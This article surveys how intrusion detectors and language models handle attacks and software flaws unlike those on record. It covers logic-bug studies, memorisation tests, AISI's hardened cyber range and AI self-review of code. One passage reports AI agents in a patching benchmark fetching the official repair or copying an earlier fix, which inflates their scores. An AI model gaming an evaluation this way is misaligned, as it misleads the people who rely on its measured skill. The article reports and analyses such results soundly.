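Even if only a small share of attackers' actions are uncommon, they can affect many attacks, because an intrusion takes many steps. If each of 15 independent steps had a 2.5% chance of being uncommon, about 32% of intrusions would contain at least one uncommon step (1 − 0.975^15). The number of steps also helps defenders, since an intruder who gets in by a new method usually has to do familiar things afterwards, such as searching for passwords and copying files. If a detector had only a 20% chance of catching each of 14 familiar steps, it would still catch at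 least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8^14), again assuming independence. In practice the steps are unlikely to be fully independent, and an intruder may switch off the monitoring first, but the chance of catching these later steps is still a good reason to watch for attackers inside a network as well as at its edge.

An attack can exploit a new flaw but follow an old method. The SharePoint flaw was new in 2025, but attackers had long been breaking into companies through flaws in internet-facing servers. Studying past breaches would not have revealed where the flaw was, but it could have led a defender to keep such servers off the public internet where possible and to limit what an intruder could reach from them.

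### Detectors that learn what is normal

Another way to catch new attacks is to train a detector on normal traffic alone and have it flag anything unusual. Such a detector needs no examples of attacks, so every attack is equally new to it. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the record from them. If trained only on normal traffic, it should reconstruct normal records well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests an attack.

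Zaro tested two detectors of this kind at the same false-positive rate of 1%. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of attacks on average and an isolation forest caught 10.5%, both worse than all four detectors trained on attacks. Normal traffic includes a lot of odd but harmless activity, and most attacks don't look stranger than 99% of normal flows, as they must to cause an alarm at this setting. Both detectors usually scored attacks as stranger than typical harmless flows, but that is of little use to an operator who can investigate only the top 1%.

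Zaro also tried a compromise, in which a detector is trained to classify each known attack family and raises an alarm unless it classifies a flow as normal with enough confidence. This raised XGBoost's average on held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

*ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) combines a model of normal traffic with continual updating. It starts with a small set of records known to be harmless and sorts newer, unlabelled traffic into clusters. It treats any cluster that contains a known harmless record as normal and the rest as suspicious, then adjusts itself to tell the two groups apart. It keeps a sample of older records so that it doesn't lose what it learned from them.

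The researchers divided each of five datasets into four or five stages with different attacks. After each stage, they tested ACORN-IDS on attacks from later stages. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. On these future attacks, its F1 averaged 52.6% when only the attacks changed between stages and 57.2% when normal traffic changed as well. In the second case, scores ranged from 28.6% on one dataset to 81.6% on another.

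Updating gave no clear advantage against attacks that had not yet appeared. SLAD, an existing method that learns only from normal traffic, averaged 58.7% in the second test. ACORN-IDS did better on attacks that had already appeared in its unlabelled data, so its main strength may be learning quickly from new attacks once they appear.

### Retraining after traffic changes

A company can also retrain its detector when traffic changes, but Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) describe three difficulties in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*. Someone usually has to label the new records as normal or malicious, which is slow and expensive. Frequent retraining uses a lot of computing power, but without it the detector falls out of date. A neural network trained only on new data may also stop recognizing old attacks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

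Their system labels new traffic itself, so no one has to label it by hand. When the traffic has changed enough, it selects a small set of old and new records that captures the difference. It then trains a copy of the detector on these records, with a penalty if the copy stops treating records as similar when the original did. In one test, the researchers trained the system on Kyoto University traffic from 2007, adapted it to traffic from 2011, and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. Across their experiments, its F1 score was up to 11.72% higher than one earlier method's and up to 7.42% higher than another's.

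These gains came from tests on traffic that had changed over the years, not on attack families missing from the training data, so they don't show how well the system would catch a new method. In one of the tests, about 98% of the normal records for 2019 were synthetic. Self-labelling also means that if the detector labels a new attack as normal traffic, retraining on that label may cause it to keep missing the attack.

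Retraining on a new attack can't begin until the attack has appeared in the data and, if people label that data, until somebody has recognised it. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before a breach is discovered. In that time, an attacker who used the same method against one company a day could break into 14 companies before the first one noticed. Until then, those companies depend on defences that don't need to recognise the attack, such as a firewall rule that admits only connections from the support office.

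## Can language models find flaws unlike those they were trained on?

An intrusion detector that works from 82 numbers about each exchange of traffic has no information about what the server is for. A language model can read a program's code, work out what the program should do, and look for places where it does something else. It doesn't need a recorded example of the same flaw, so gaps in the record of past breaches may limit it less than they limit the detector.

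Here is an invented example from an online shop:

```
def refund(order):
    if order.paid:
        send_money(order.customer, order.amount)
```

The refund function never records that it has paid, so a customer who asks twice gets the money twice. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would miss this, and a traffic detector would probably classify both requests as normal. But anyone who knows what a refund is can supply the missing invariant, that total refunds for an order must never exceed the payment.

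Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how well language models find logic bugs, which are faults where software breaks the often unwritten rules for how it should work.

### Twenty-one known bugs

The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database program SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in two compression tools. They gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, the code from before each repair and tested four methods:

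- In code review, the model reads the code as an agent and looks for flaws.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove that the code is right, without a proof checker. A step it cannot prove points to a possible bug.
- In assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer search for inputs that expose a fault.
- In symbolic execution, a program called an engine works through the code with symbols in place of actual values, to calculate which inputs lead to which results. The model directs the engine.

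In "blind" trials, the model had only the code and had to infer the invariant. In "informed" trials, the researchers also gave it the invariant that the bug violates. According to Help Net Security, a bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The model had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed only one success.

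| Method | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found with the invariant supplied (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The two methods that rely most on reading and reasoning did far better than the two built around older tools. With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Supplying the invariant had a much larger effect. When given the invariant, the model could nearly always find an input that broke it, so most of its failures without that help came from not working out which invariant to check.

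The informed results make the task look easier than it is in practice, though. A real program has a great many invariants, and the researchers supplied the one they already knew the code violated. A company reviewing new code doesn't have this hint, but it can often list the few rules that matter most to it, such as who may log in to a server.

O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* recommends a similar approach, telling the model why each requirement exists. "Implement a duplicate key check" gives the model little to reason about. It can do more if it is told that users rely on the program to reject ambiguous input because they might otherwise accept corrupted data without noticing. The article describes a review tool that took some of its requirements from users' problem reports and found a bug in Gson, a widely used Google library.

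### Memory or reasoning?

Newer models found more of the 21 bugs. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the newer models were also trained on more recent text, which could include reports of these bugs. To test for this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs. Sonnet 5 seemed to recall three, but it was about as likely to claim it remembered bugs that the researchers had invented, so its answers were probably guesses. Opus 5 and later models each recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024, but no more than one of the 11 later bugs.

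No model recalled the remaining nine bugs. All nine must date from after 2024, since at least one model recalled all ten of the older bugs. Subtracting the results for these nine from the totals gives the following comparison:

| Model | Found among the 12 bugs that some model recalled | Found among the 9 bugs that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
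| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the older bugs and 56% of the newer ones. Memory may explain some of this gap, but the older bugs may also have been easier to find. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs, yet it also did better on the older ones (33% against 11%).

The five finds in the second group are the study's best evidence that a model can find a flaw that was absent from its training data. But the group had only nine bugs, so the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 21% to 86%. A model's failure to describe a bug when asked is also imperfect proof that the training data lacked it. The model might have trained on the repaired code, which could help it identify the older version as wrong.

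### What old flaws can measure

A benchmark built from old flaws measures a mixture of memory and skill. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the flaws and finds all of those, and finds a share r of the rest by reasoning. Its score is

```
score = m + (1 − m) × r
```

A model that has memorized half the flaws in a test and can find 30% of unfamiliar ones scores 65%. A model that has memorized none but can find 60% of unfamiliar ones scores only 60%, even though it is twice as good at finding new flaws.

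Researchers can retrain a small detector without one family of attacks, then test whether it catches them. Few can retrain a large language model this way, so most have to test it on flaws disclosed after its training cutoff. Such a test doesn't last, because the next model may have trained on those flaws.

Models can also find the answers during a test. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University in which AI agents tried to repair 112 old security bugs. One agent with web access fetched the official repair within its first four actions. Another found an earlier related repair in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. The researchers point out that a human developer would reasonably do the same, but a benchmark that allows it does not measure how well the agent would repair a new flaw. Scores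 can also be too low for reasons unrelated to skill. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

A similar dispute concerns one of the best-known AI finds, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic credited to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The blog flyingpenguin (2026), a persistent critic of such announcements, argues that the model remembered the flaw instead of discovering it, because its training data included a 2007 fix for the same shared code that nobody had applied to FreeBSD. If so, the find was still useful because the flaw remained open, but it would show only that a model can recognize a known flaw in another system, not that it can find one unlike any on record.

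### New flaws of familiar kinds

A model can't remember a flaw from its training data if nobody had recorded it. While working on the 21 bugs, the models in Anthropic's study found 316 others in the same outdated versions. Of these, 189 (60%) were already fixed or known to the developers, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A language model judged which findings were real, so the 127 are less certain than the 189.

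The researchers also searched software in current use and found several dozen faults in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Code review revealed a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine, and another in Caliptra, a chip security project, that could let a chip run unverified firmware. Apple and the Caliptra project each fixed the flaw in its own code before Anthropic published its report.

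The Rust and Linux findings also matter for proofs, because both programs do checks that other software relies on. Rust is meant to guarantee that code without the keyword "unsafe" never touches invalid memory, but its compiler accepted a short program that did. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the fault was more than seven years old and still open on 3 December. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust developers to confirm the bug before he reported it.

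There were no reports of this bug for a model to train on, but the kind of bug was well known, and Rust's developers have about 178 similar issues open. The same is true of a much larger set of bugs. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 85 matched a public record, and in most of those cases others published the vulnerability two to eight weeks after NOVA found it.

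About 92% of NOVA's findings were of types that fuzzers don't usually catch. Many were access control flaws, where a program checks who users are but not whether they may do what they ask. These categories are also old, with many published examples. The company has not named any of the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count.

According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower.

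The model was worse at judging how serious its findings were. It rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, and only one of those ratings held up. The developers scored one of these "critical" flaws at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential to use it. The code often doesn't show who holds such a credential, so a reviewer also needs the threat model, which a person usually has to supply.

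It is unclear how far these results extend to unusual software. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. That suggests a broader skill than matching known bugs. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that such models perform best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and custom banking software. The logic-bug study doesn't show how well they work on such systems, because SQLite, Rust and Linux all resemble the training data.

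### A network with no planted way in

Tests of attack skills often contain a weakness that the designers planted for the model to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still took control of their target without human help. The first model to complete an earlier test, in April 2026, faced only a small, weakly defended network.

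Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not interrupted by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful run cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The designers had not planned a solution, so the models could not have memorised one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, which it had not seen on any of its earlier networks. This is good evidence that recent models can combine what they know in ways not found in any breach record.

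This result is weaker evidence about real companies. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff, human or AI, responded to the attack. One Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended, although the models had no login credentials. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and they are little evidence of the success rate on other networks.

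In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Results on real products are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports tests of the model on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its success rates were 63% on "Easy" challenges, 30% on "Medium" and 39% on "Hard", at least double those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

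### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Proofs of security protocols usually assume that the cryptography is unbroken. OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly in December 2026 that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed and correct code does not remove them.

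The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They told the US government about the findings and restricted access to the results, and they are not publishing their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

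Other results concern the post-quantum methods themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, one paper contains a quantum algorithm that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is much slower than existing methods. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that both standards use.

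Both announcements suggest that AI can find things that specialists had not published, though nobody outside a small group can yet judge how new the reasoning was behind the weaknesses described in the joint statement. Either way, a protocol's designers should make it easy to replace one encryption method with another, because a proof about the protocol's messages will not reveal a failure in the mathematics behind the encryption.

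### The same models in an attacker's hands

Defenders can use these models to find unfamiliar flaws before release, but attackers with similar models can also find them afterwards. An attack that exploits such a flaw may not resemble any recorded attack, so a detector trained on past attacks could easily miss it.

Attackers have an easier task than reviewers, because they may need only one flaw that the review missed. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and a review has a 56% chance of finding each one, the rate for Mythos 5.2 on the nine unrecalled bugs. If the chances are independent, the review will find all ten only about 0.3% of the time (0.56^10), and will miss four or five on average.

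If a model's review misses flaws by chance, an attacker who runs the same model again may find some of them, and so may a defender who repeats the review. If the model cannot detect the flaws at all, an attacker using it will miss them too, and the danger comes from a later model that can detect them. Defenders therefore gain a lot from access to a strong model before attackers have it, but only if they fix the flaws it finds. For NOVA, Palo Alto Networks estimates that organisations take an average of 55 days to install a patch.

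That head start could be short. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the strongest ones, so open models will probably have abilities like those of the Astra models during 2027. People can run downloaded models without the developer's monitoring.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That figure doesn't measure how novel the attacks were. The accounts that Anthropic banned up to March 2026 suggest that attackers may mostly be using AI to do familiar things faster. Haigh recommends removing unnecessary internet access, repairing known flaws within hours and preparing to isolate compromised systems. His advice is useful whether or not the attacks are new, because it doesn't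 depend on recognising them.

### Can a model review its own work?

If a language model can find flaws that people missed for seven years, a company might ask the model to check the configurations it writes. *The Bug That Shipped*, an independent blog post by Vagabond Research, tested this idea. In 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for tasks that invite ten common production failures, then reviewed their own code. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time in an ordinary review, and every time when asked what could break in production.

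One task was to write a function that contacts another service and retries if the service fails. The models' code waited one second before the first retry, then two, then four. If the service fails for many clients at once, they may all retry at the same moments and overload it again. The usual remedy is to vary each wait at random. The models called the code's logic sound when asked to review it, but they explained the problem and recommended the remedy when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it simultaneously.

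The perfect score calls for some caution because asking about 1,000 simultaneous clients gives away much of the answer. The faults were also well-known reliability problems, not new security flaws. Still, the result resembles the one for logic bugs, where a model that had missed many faults found nearly all of them once it had the right invariant. A model may have the knowledge to find a fault but not apply it when the request is open-ended.

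Specific questions about the firewall rule are therefore better than the instruction "review this configuration". They could include whether any address outside 203.0.113.0/24 can reach port 22, which other ports are open, and what changes if a network link fails. Someone other than the rule's author should write these questions, because a model that missed the database port when writing the rule may also miss it when writing the questions.

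The Vagabond result doesn't show that authorship was the cause, since the models might have done just as badly on someone else's code. But a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots is a real concern, and simple arithmetic shows why. The share of changes that go live with a serious fault is

```
share with a fault × share of those faults that the reviewer misses
```

Suppose 10% of an AI's configurations have a serious fault, and a reviewer misses 20% of serious faults in general. If it also misses 20% of this AI's faults, 2% of the configurations go live with a serious fault. But if the reviewer is a copy of the AI and misses 80% of the AI's faults, 8% do. Testing the reviewer on other people's mistakes would not reveal this higher miss rate.

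GPT-5.3 Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing in a fresh session removes the earlier conversation but not the tendencies the model acquired in training. Using a different model as the reviewer is likely to help more, since the models in Jing and colleagues' tests missed different bugs. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

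Trying to prove code correct can expose bugs that a language model misses when it reviews the code. Category Labs, which is verifying the software of the Monad blockchain, used both methods, with Claude as the reviewer. Its *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that one of the proofs exposed an operation with no defined result in C++, which Claude's ordinary review had missed.
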